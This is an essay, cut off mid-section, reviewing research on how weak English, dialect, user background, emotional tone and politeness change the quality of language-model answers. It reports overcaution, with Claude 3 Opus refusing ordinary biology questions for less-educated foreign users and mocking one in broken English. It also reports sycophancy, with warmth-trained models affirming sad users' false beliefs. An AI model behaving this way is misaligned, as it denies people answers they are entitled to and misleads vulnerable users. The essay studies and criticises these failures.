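Zhou and colleagues gave the same random sample of 5,000 prompts to 34 open-weight models. One of the 34, Qwen3.8-27B, also rated every answer, including its own, from 1 to 5. When rating, it received a good translation of the original request instead of the clumsy version, so bad English in the prompt could not lower the rating directly.

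To check the judge, two people rated 100 of the answers. They agreed fairly well (0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of their ratings. Such a judge is unreliable on any single answer, but it can still detect an average difference across 170,000 answers, as long as its mistakes don't depend on how fluent the prompt was.

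Zhou and colleagues tested only three models, all fairly small. When a prompt was thin in content, badly organized or limited in vocabulary, the answer tended to have the same weakness, though the models did not copy users' spelling and grammar mistakes. If this holds more widely, a person who asks in weak English for a job application will tend to get one that is spelled correctly but less well organized than the one a fluent writer would get.

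Answers were also rated lower overall, by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each one-point drop in a dimension of fluency on the four-point scale. Content and mechanics, which covers spelling and punctuation, had the largest effects. Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities, but the result for mechanics fits poorly with that. Spelling mistakes may make a request harder to interpret even when the answer doesn't repeat them.

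The evidence on grammar is weaker. In a second analysis, Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of similar requests translated at different levels, again with three models. Requests with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still tended to get better answers, but those with better grammar tended to get slightly worse ones. Organization made almost no difference to overall quality in this analysis, and the main estimate excludes it because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions.

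The effect of content may partly come from missing information. For the lowest content level, the translating model was told to produce ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". No model can fully answer a request that has lost its details, and the judge compared the answer with the complete request. Human ratings of 100 translations showed almost no link between the content level and how well the meaning survived, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

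### A comparison with model size

Zhou and colleagues compare these effects with the benefit of a bigger model. In their data, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. If each level of fluency adds 0.10 points, which is near the middle of their range, a drop of two levels in one dimension lowers the score by 0.20 points, about as much as switching to a model a tenth of the size.

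The same figures give an exchange rate for any drop in fluency. Their estimate treats each tenfold increase in size as worth the same 0.21 points, so a loss of d points is equivalent to using a model smaller by a factor of

10^(d / 0.21).

A one-level drop that loses 0.10 points is therefore like using a model about a third of the size. A loss of 0.04 points, the low end of the range, is like dividing the model's size by 1.6, and a loss of 0.14 points, the high end, is like dividing it by 4.6.

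People with weak English are usually weak in several dimensions at once, and the losses add up. The four estimated effects range from 0.04 to 0.14, so a writer one level lower in all four dimensions would lose between 0.26 and 0.46 points on a five-point scale. Even the smaller loss is more than the benefit of a tenfold larger model. If the effect is equally large at every step, the difference between the bottom and top levels in all four would be 0.78 to 1.38 points.

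The comparison can also overstate the problem. A tenfold increase in model size adds only 0.21 points, perhaps because even small models write acceptable emails. On difficult mathematics, where size matters more, the same loss of fluency might equal a much smaller change in size.

FABLE covers one pair of languages, and speakers of Arabic or Spanish make different mistakes from speakers of Chinese. A model produced the weak English, and real learners may write differently. The largest of the 34 models has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems. Zhou and colleagues also held answer length constant in their main estimate, so it leaves out any harm from weak prompts leading to answers that are too short.

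### Questions with one right answer

In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected English from real people instead of simulating it. They gave 124 native and non-native speakers tasks such as writing a question that should lead the model to a particular answer. They then gave the 12,519 usable prompts to five models.

On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. Claude 3 Sonnet and a small Qwen model also did significantly better for native speakers, by about one percentage point or less. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant difference.

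The gap reversed when the models had to guess a food review's star rating. GPT-4o was right for 84% of the non-native speakers' reviews and 77% of the native speakers'. Its mistakes on native speakers' reviews leaned toward ratings that were too high, possibly because native speakers phrase complaints more mildly. The non-native speakers also did slightly better overall on tasks that required longer texts, though the result varied from task to task.

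Most participants described their English as C1 or C2, the two highest levels of the European scale for language learners. The results therefore provide little evidence about beginners, for whom the gap could be much larger.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, used a model to rewrite six standard tests in the English of basic and intermediate learners, with mistakes typical of speakers of ten languages. They then tested seven models on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.9 points on tests of knowledge and 22.6 points on tests of reasoning.

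These losses probably overstate the effect of learner English. On a test of school mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B each scored about 96% on the original questions. When the questions were rewritten in basic learner English, they scored 76.7%, 76.5% and 76.7%. Three such different models would be unlikely to score almost the same unless the rewriting had made many questions unanswerable.

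Another test asks which of two things a sentence refers to. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 91.1% to 44.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the rewriting had removed the clues. Lee and colleagues used a second model to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, but human reviewers found that about one in six of the rewrites it approved still did. The true drop in scores for beginners probably lies between the single point that Reusens and colleagues measured for advanced speakers and the drops in *Trans-EnV*.

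### When the model knows who is asking

Reusens and colleagues also told the models whether the user was a native speaker. With correct labels, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on the objective tasks was 88% for native speakers and 63% for non-native speakers. When the researchers swapped the labels, accuracy was 63% for native speakers labeled as non-native and 87% for non-native speakers labeled as native. The label changed accuracy by about 24 points, and the writing itself made almost no difference.

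The cause was a poor adjustment to the user. When Sonnet was told to respond as if to a non-native speaker, it answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, although nobody had asked for another language. The label barely affected GPT-4o.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), the best-known study of this kind, also described the user outright, in a short biography placed before each multiple-choice question. One biography was of Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and repairs old cars. Another was of a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

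To isolate the effect of schooling, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education but had similar language and identical hobbies. This table shows the results on the science questions.

| Correct answers (%) | No biography | American, more schooling | American, less schooling | Iranian, more schooling | Iranian, less schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
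| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 gave almost equally good answers to everyone. Claude 3 Opus lost 2.4 points when the American user had less schooling and 25.5 points when the Iranian user did. Llama 3 did worse with any user biography in the prompt than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. Irrelevant text in the prompt seems to have hurt Llama 3 more than bias about schooling did.

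All three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA when the biography described a non-native English speaker. Claude and Llama showed a similar drop on the science questions, but the statistical evidence was weaker. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both non-native speakers and less educated.

Claude's refusals followed the same pattern. It declined to answer 3.6% of questions that came without a user biography, 3.0% from less educated Americans, 3.8% from educated foreign users and 10.9% from less educated foreign users. Neither little schooling nor being foreign on its own raised refusals much, but the combination tripled them. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of the time for every group.

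Some of the refused questions were ordinary school biology. Claude would not tell a less educated foreign user when ovulation usually occurs, and suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead. It answered the same question correctly for everyone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking. In one reply, Claude correctly identified a bar graph but wrote in imitation broken English and addressed the user as Alexei.

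Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the model to withhold answers from people it might mislead. They also suspect that human raters with little knowledge of a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe. The experiment did not test either explanation.

The study never changed the wording of the questions, so it does not show what happens when someone simply asks a question in weak English. It also doesn't completely separate the effect of a user's background from that of their writing, because the biographies of non-native speakers were in broken English. Each group had only a few biographies, and their details affected the scores. With two other biographies of less educated Iranians, Claude scored about 80% on the science questions instead of 69%.

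Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) published the work under the same title in the proceedings of AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference. MIT News' *Study*, the university's account from February 2026, names the same three models, so the later publication date doesn't make these results evidence about the models of 2026.

Newer work supports the broader concern that background information can distract a model. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested factual questions with irrelevant details about the user, and found that these details could make a model lose a correct answer or refuse to answer because they were irrelevant. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) followed up the work of Poole-Dayan and colleagues with two newer, small models. They asked the models to complete text from Wikipedia in one sentence, on subjects such as religion and politics. Some prompts stated that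 the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man, and others gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English.

Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, but the other model, Gemma 3 12B, often failed to complete the sentence, usually responding with a request for the full prompt, which it already had. This happened in about 29% of cases when the user said he was Black, 5% when the instruction was in African American English, and 4% when it was in standard English with no description of the user.

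Haq and Saldías's counts suggest that describing the user at all caused most of the failures. The statements "I'm White" and "I'm Singaporean" led to failures in roughly 19% of cases on average, and "I'm Black" led to more. Dialect did about as well as plain standard English because neither prompt contained a description. Haq and Saldías call the low failure rate for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect slips past the model's safety training, but the absence of a description is a simpler explanation.

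Few people describe their background when they ask a question. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and other assistants can store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. A person who once mentioned leaving school early might then get worse answers without mentioning it again.

### Dialects of English

Unlike people with weak English, dialect speakers are fluent and follow regular grammar rules, which differ from those of the standard language. In African American English, for example, "She always be studying" is a correct sentence with a specific meaning. A test of prompt fluency based on standard grammar would mark it as a mistake.

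For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues paid 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that no essential information was missing.

| Correct answers (%) | Standard English | African American English | Difference (points) |
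|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | −11.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | −4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | −5.5 |
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | −2.6 |

About 9 of the 11.6 points GPT-4o lost came from the 240 planning tasks, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. Telling it to reason step by step removed much of that loss. o1, the only model in the table that OpenAI had specifically trained to reason before answering, lost the least. Newer reasoning models may do better still, but these experiments ended in December 2024.

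Tests with automatically generated dialect show smaller losses. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a program to apply the grammatical rules of six dialects to standard questions. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, GPT-4o-mini lost 1.7 to 2.8 points in five of the dialects. It lost 6.1 points in Chicano English, but that figure comes from a much smaller set of questions.

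Pan and colleagues report losses of up to about 20%, but that figure includes only questions a model had answered correctly in standard English. Gemma 2B got 21.6% of those wrong in Singaporean English, yet its overall score was 34.1% in both varieties, because it gained as many correct answers as it lost. With four options per question, a score of 34.1% means the model was often guessing, and any rewording will change some of its guesses.

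Their analysis of single grammatical rules is more useful. Three rules caused much of the loss: using "it" where standard English has "there", as in "It's a store on the corner"; leaving out "is" before a noun; and using "y'all". Each accounted for at least 45% of the loss from the whole dialect on the questions where it applied. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by training on a short list of constructions, several of which occur in more than one dialect.

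Lee and colleagues, who also tested 18 dialects, found average losses of 1.3 points on knowledge and 4.7 on reasoning. Most of the reasoning loss came from the test about what a sentence refers to, where the rewriting may again have removed clues. Human-written dialect is the better test. Lin and colleagues got smaller losses when they tried to reproduce their own results with artificial, rule-based changes, because the rules miss conversational habits that real speakers bring to their writing.

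Other recent studies test whether models can recognize and write dialect. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble identifying varieties of English, and concludes that such a model cannot reliably understand the people who use them. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can answer a question correctly without knowing that the person who asked it is Nigerian.

De Timmerman (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, used recorded conversations instead of invented text. Of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was best at detecting features of the dialect but used the fewest when continuing a conversation. Whether it should use more is a question of accommodation, and some speakers would find an imitation of their dialect as unwelcome as Alexei's broken English. Neither study measured whether speakers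 of a dialect get correct answers.

### The cost in extra turns

Zhou and colleagues tested only the first answer in each conversation. A user who gets a poor answer can usually ask again, and may end up with a result as good as a fluent writer's. Zhou and colleagues argue that having to send extra messages is still unfair, because the less fluent user needs more time and effort to get the same result.

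The extra work adds up over many requests. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each message has an 80% chance of getting a usable answer if the writer is fluent and a 70% chance if the writer is less fluent. If attempts are independent, the average number of messages needed per request is one divided by that chance, or 1.25 for the fluent writer and 1.43 for the less fluent one. Over 100 requests, the less fluent writer sends about 18 more messages, which take about 36 minutes at two minutes each. Real attempts are not independent, since a second message in the same weak English may fail for the same reason as the first.

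The effort each message takes also differs between people. Someone writing in a second language may need several minutes to explain what was wrong with an answer, which is harder than making the original request. When Gemma responded with a request for a prompt it already had, the user had to work out what input the model needed before trying again.

Some users with limited English have had better experiences. In a small study of a chatbot called Sophia, described in *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), four participants said they could communicate well with it in short, broken English. One was surprised that after such brief messages "it can reply a long long thing that is correct". Another had trouble with the vocabulary in its replies, which can also force a user to write again.

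Asking again only helps people who notice that something is wrong. Someone who asks for an English email because they can't write one may not be able to tell that the result is badly organized, and a student who gets a wrong answer about biology may believe it. These users send no extra messages, so a count of turns would make them look well served.

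## The cost to people who are distressed, hurried or new to a subject

People who are upset, rushed or new to a subject probably lose more through what they leave out of a message than through its tone. In a large experiment on medical advice, language models given the full description of a case named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, while members of the public using the same models did so about a third of the time. Emotional wording also changes some of the medical advice that models give, and several models that researchers had trained to sound warm were much less accurate when users expressed sadness. Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

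### Why these users can adjust least

A calm user who gets a poor answer can reread the question, notice what is missing and try again. Stress makes this harder because it narrows attention to the threat. A frightened parent may describe a child's breathing in detail and forget to mention the medicine the child took an hour earlier. Someone in a hurry types a fragment such as "chest tight since am normal?" with no age, medical history or other symptoms. A beginner may not know which details matter or whether an answer is wrong. Some people writing in a second language may also struggle to tell when an answer is wrong.

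These users therefore tend to have the most to gain from better wording and the least ability to produce it. If a user loses L points of accuracy because of wording, and advice on how to write lets the user recover a share a of that loss, then

remaining loss = L × (1 − a).

In an invented example, a calm expert loses 3 points and recovers 80% of them by following the advice, while a frightened beginner loses 6 points and recovers 20%. The expert's loss falls to 0.6 points and the beginner's to 4.8. The advice helps both, but the gap between their losses grows from 3 points to 4.2.

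The pattern has exceptions. A doctor in a hurry may write a fragment that contains all the necessary information, and a beginner can ask, "What do you need to know from me?" Distress also passes, and many questions can wait until it does, but the question of whether to call an ambulance can't.

### Patients' messages in different words

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether the wording of a patient's message changes the advice a model gives. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a short medical record and a patient's question, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for help. They altered each text in nine ways meant to keep the medical facts the same, and gave the altered versions to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. They used Llama 3 8B, the smallest of the four, to label whether each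 answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get a test or other resource.

Because answers vary between runs, Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the changes they saw when they reran the original message. This table shows the remaining changes in advice on managing at home, averaged over the four models.

| Alteration (effects in percentage points) | Advice changed | Changed toward less care | Wrongly changed toward less care |
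|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedged, uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks for periods | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Dramatic language, as in a message beginning "Oh god, I've developed a rash on my arms and legs", changed the advice most often and caused the largest rise in patients wrongly told to look after themselves. That mistake could delay treatment for someone reacting badly to a cancer drug.

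The table is weaker evidence about emotion than it first appears, because lower-case text and a swapped gender did almost as much harm as dramatic language. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of general brittleness and do not claim that any one change reliably pushes advice in one direction. The method may also exaggerate the effect of dramatic language. Llama 3 8B wrote four of the nine alterations, including the dramatic and hedged ones, and a simple program made the other five. All four of Llama's alterations changed the advice more often than any of the program's, so Llama may have altered more than it was instructed to.

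Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so if the models wrongly told more people to stay at home, they must have made fewer mistakes of other kinds, perhaps by sending fewer people to a doctor needlessly. Patients are still worse off, because a missed emergency usually does more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

A second experiment used 1,333 clinical cases and presented some of them as simulated conversations in which GPT-4 played the patient. Altering the cases lowered diagnostic accuracy by about seven points on average, and typos, capital letters and a swapped gender each lowered it by a similar amount. It is surprising that such different changes had nearly the same effect, so some other difference between the original and altered runs may have contributed. The experiment did not include dramatic or hedged language, because clinicians had written the cases.

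### When members of the public ask

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied what people leave out. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and 1,298 adults in the UK each received one or two. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

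| At least one relevant condition named (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The participants who used their own methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming conditions correctly compared with those who used a model. Success at choosing what to do was about the same in all the groups, and most participants in every group chose wrongly.

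Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in only 7 of those did the participant add symptoms later. The participants had the whole scenario in front of them, but they had to decide which details to type, which is difficult without medical training.

Participants also struggled to use the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

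The experiment did not vary tone, and most of the loss has little to do with it. A model that answered equally well in any tone would still lack the facts that participants left out. But phrasing may have contributed. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Random variation between answers could also explain that difference.

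### How much better questions could recover

The figures from Bean and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much a model could gain by asking for missing details. On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario and in 68.6% when they talked to participants. The rate fell by about 26 points because information did not reach the model or the model misread it. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

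Suppose that perfect questioning raised the models' success in conversation to 94.9%. If participants still turned the same proportion of good conversations into good final answers, their success rate would be at most about

94.9 × (34.5 / 68.6) = 47.7%.

That is 13 points better than 34.5%, which recovers about a fifth of the roughly 60 points lost. The true gain could be larger, because a model with more information could offer fewer wrong suggestions, making the right one easier to recognize. On these figures, though, better questions alone would leave most of the loss, and models would also have to present their conclusions more clearly.

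People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 US adults discuss their own health concerns with two chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version of it that the researchers, who work at Google, had adapted to ask for context. Participants preferred the version that asked questions, including for helpfulness, relevance and efficiency.

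These are opinions, and the study of UK adults suggests people often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Also, only the questioning chatbot showed its best answer so far in a separate panel, which may account for some of the preference. The panel is a good idea for people in a hurry, because they can act on the current answer without finishing the conversation. In an earlier round of interviews, Sayres and colleagues tried a version that asked four to ten questions before answering, a delay that would be dangerous in an emergency.

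According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models advise patients on when to seek care, the best reply to a vague description of symptoms may be a few targeted questions and brief safety precautions. A long answer that mixes home remedies, emergency warnings and questions can leave a patient unsure what to do first.

A chatbot could also ask questions from a fixed list. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes one that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It interpreted simulated patients' replies and chose the right next step 99.1% of the time. But when Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their scores on each scenario also did not predict people's scores. The flowchart result therefore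 does not show how the chatbot would perform with a frightened person who answers a different question from the one it asked.

Users also can't supply some missing information, even if the model asks for it. According to HealthManagement.org's *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, models lost the most accuracy when researchers removed physical examination findings or test results from a case. Someone at home usually has neither, so the model can only recommend an examination or tests.

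Newer systems still seriously misjudge urgency. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a current consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. Researchers wrote those cases, so real patients leaving out details cannot explain the errors.

A more realistic test would begin with the kind of message patients send. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses four cases by physicians that open with incomplete, misspelled messages and reveal the danger gradually. It checks whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects unsafe plans. Although four cases can demonstrate a failure, they are too few to show how common it is.

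### Sadness and wrong answers

A distressed user may also get a worse answer even when their question leaves nothing out. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style and trained five models on the rewrites. They then tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the researchers added a sad statement to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the difference grew to 11.9 points. Expressions of anger or happiness did not significantly change the difference.

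The detailed results of the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) show a split between the models that doesn't appear in the average.

| Correct answers (%) | Original model | Original, sad user | Warm model | Warm, sad user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 90.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.5 | 78.6 | 73.7 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 58.1 |
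| Mistral Small | 83.0 | 81.7 | 67.9 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.6 | 73.0 | 60.8 |

Users' sadness changed the accuracy of the original models by 1.3 points or less, which is consistent with the small average effects of emotional prefixes in other tests. After the warmth training, sadness lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points for three of the models and slightly raised it for the other two. Training can therefore make a model sensitive to users' sadness, but it doesn't always do so.

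The warm models were least accurate when a sad user also stated a false belief, as in "I think the Earth is flat," even though someone who is both upset and mistaken particularly needs correction. In these cases, the warm version of Qwen was right 49.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the original. Adding sadness to a false belief lowered the original models' accuracy by about 2 points at most.

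Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth caused the overall loss of accuracy. They trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations without making the replies warmer, and accuracy often fell anyway. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9 points on the test of common misconceptions whether the replies were warm or not. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between long training conversations and short test questions caused most of the loss.

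This could explain some of the overall loss, but it explains the effect of sadness less well. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen on the same conversations but with replies in a cold, direct style. A sad statement lowered the cold version's accuracy by 0.4 points and the warm version's by about 12. Since both versions learned from the same conversations, the style of the replies is the likelier cause.

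The newest commercial model in the warmth experiments was GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues used mainly small models, including Qwen3 8B, which is newer than GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may have better ways to combine warmth with accuracy, and that real messages may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question. People asking about their own health or money seem more likely to write such messages than people asking trivia questions.

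*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (Bardol, 2025) is less informative about emotion than its title suggests. Bardol gave GPT-4 positive, neutral and negative versions of 52 questions and had the model classify its own answers. He reports that GPT-4 responds to negative prompts with reassurance, which he calls "emotional rebound".

But the prompts were leading questions, such as "It's obvious that coffee improves concentration, isn't it?" Half of the answers to positive versions were positive, compared with 15% for neutral versions, which could mean that GPT-4 tended to agree with the user. Bardol did not check whether the answers were true. He also reports 21 negative answers in one place but gives percentages that imply 13 in another. The study ran each prompt once on a March 2025 version of GPT-4 and did not test other models.

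Self-doubt, which many beginners express, seems to have little effect on its own. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) found that expressions of insecurity changed accuracy by no more than 0.03%, the smallest change for any emotion it tested.

### Messages written in real distress or haste

None of these experiments compares a message written in distress with a calm version of the same request. The study by Gourabathina and colleagues comes closest, because it used Reddit posts by real people, some of them plainly frightened. One post describes a first seizure and a family that does not take it seriously, and ends with a plea for help. But the researchers used these posts as the baseline and compared them with more dramatic versions, so the results do not show how the writers' own fear affected the models' answers.

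Participants in the UK study acted out a scenario, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of having the symptoms. Sayres and colleagues used people's own concerns, but they excluded questions about mental health and asked everyone to spend at least three minutes with each chatbot. There is even less evidence about haste. Adding typos and lower case makes a message look hurried but removes no facts, whereas people in a hurry often leave some out.

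Researchers could measure both effects with messages that people sent in real emergencies and agreed to share. For each message, an editor would write a calm version with the same facts, then a second calm version that adds the missing facts after an interview with the sender. Clinicians would rate a model's answers to all three without knowing which version each answer was for. The difference between the first two ratings would measure how much the distressed wording worsened the answer, and the difference between the last two would measure how much the missing facts did.

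## Telling users how to write

Advice to users works best when it is about what to include in a request. Giving context, stating a goal and showing an example should help with almost any model, whereas advice on tone works only for some models and can go out of date within months. Both kinds of advice help only people who come across them and can follow them while typing, which leaves out many of the users who lose most from models' sensitivity to tone.

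### What the guides recommend

The companies that train models publish prompting guides, mainly for programmers and businesses. OpenAI's April 2025 guide to GPT-4.1 says that capital letters and offers of bribes or tips are generally unnecessary, and recommends starting without them. Anthropic's November 2025 advice for Claude Opus 4.5 is to tone down aggressive instructions. For example, it recommends a plain instruction to use a tool in place of an older prompt's demand in capitals, which can make the model use the tool too often. Google's guide to Gemini 3, from the same month, recommends direct requests without overly persuasive language. This advice concerns emphasis and pressure, which would include threats, and does not discourage users from writing "please".

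Jagannathan and Mirchandani found that coding models did best with neutral prompts, and they advised programmers to write in a neutral, professional tone. They also proposed "Tonal Resilience" as a standard test for future models, which would put some of the work on developers.

Bolder advice came from institutions and the press. The headline of *The Politeness Paradox*, a United Nations University article, credits rudeness with "shockingly better results". The article's evidence is the 2025 experiment in which ChatGPT-4o answered 50 questions slightly better after very rude prompts than after very polite ones. But the article tells readers not to insult the model, and recommends dropping "please" and "would you mind", opening with a command, and specifying the format of the answer.

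UNU suggests that rude prompts work because they are shorter and more direct, but the prefixes it quotes don't fit that explanation. "Please answer the following question:" has five words and "If you're not completely clueless, answer this:" has seven, yet the ruder prompt scored higher. The neutral version had no prefix and scored in the middle.

The article's sample prompts also change tone and specificity at the same time. One original prompt politely asks for a summary of an article's main points. The improved version asks for three key arguments, each with a quoted sentence and a page number. It would probably get a more useful answer, but only because it describes what the user wants. Adding "please" would be unlikely to do any harm.

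Two articles published two days apart in November 2026 gave readers opposite advice. On the 20th, *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* (Caddy, 2026) told them that rudeness could be making their answers worse. On the 22nd, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, opened with the 50-question result. The Fortune article did include the researchers' warning that insults could make chatbots less pleasant and accessible and encourage harmful habits of communication. It also noted that most users can no longer get ChatGPT-4o, the model the headline was based on.

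### Four conditions for advice to work

Advice on phrasing has to meet four conditions before it improves anyone's answers:

- It is true for the model the person is using.
- It stays true when the developer updates or replaces that model.
- It reaches the person.
- The person can follow it at the moment they need an answer.

Failing any one of these is enough to make the advice useless, so the conditions multiply. Let m be the share of users whose model the advice suits, s the share of those for whom it remains right after updates, r the share of those who come across it, and f the share of their messages in which they follow it. If losses are spread evenly across users and messages, the share of the total loss that the advice can recover is at most

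a = m × s × r × f.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the advice suits 80% of users' models and still works after updates for 80% of those users. Suppose also that 30% of users see the advice and follow it half the time. Then a = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.096, so more than 90% of the loss remains. Advice that suited every model forever would raise the figure only to 0.15, because most people still wouldn't see it or use it. The formula can also overstate the benefit, because it assumes that wrong advice has no effect when it may do harm.

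### Finding a tone that suits every model

A user who doesn't know which tone suits a model needs advice that works reasonably well for all models. The table shows how many points of accuracy a user would lose by using each tone instead of the model's best one, based on Dobariya and Kumar's published results for four models on 570 questions.

| Recommended tone | Average loss over four models | Largest loss for any model |
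|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Very polite | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Rude | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Very rude | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Flattering | 4.6 | 12.5 |
| Threatening | 5.5 | 11.1 |

The first four tones differ by less than half a point on average, too little to justify choosing among them. Advice to avoid threats, heavy flattery and strong insults would have been sound for these models. Following advice to be very rude would have lowered the scores of the two cheaper models by between four and six points.

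The recommendation to write neutrally is therefore reasonable, although neutral prompts don't always work best. They did worst of all seven tones with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users can't see such differences in a chat window, and a customer typing to a bank's assistant usually can't tell which model is answering.

Cost can also distort advice on tone. Kumar told Quiroz-Gutierrez that polite and flattering prompts produce longer answers, which cost more to generate. A company that pays for every word might conclude that its staff should be curt. But the hostile prompts in that experiment also included demands for speed or brevity, and users can ask for a shorter answer without being hostile.

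### Advice that expires

UNU described the benefit of rudeness as "real and replicable" within the limits of the study. The benefit had almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the test in February 2026. By November, most users had lost access to the model, but the headlines were still circulating.

The developers' own guides show the same problem with emphasis. OpenAI warned that GPT-4.1 might give too much weight to capitals or bribes in existing prompts. Anthropic's advice to soften aggressive wording also addresses techniques left over from older models. Users adopted these techniques because older models tended to overlook plain instructions, but a model that follows instructions more closely can overreact to the added emphasis.

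Whenever a new model comes out, a software company can rerun its tests and rewrite its prompts. Private users rarely have a set of test questions, and they may not notice that the model has changed. They are more likely to keep using a trick they learned from a headline two years earlier.

### How many people the advice would have to reach

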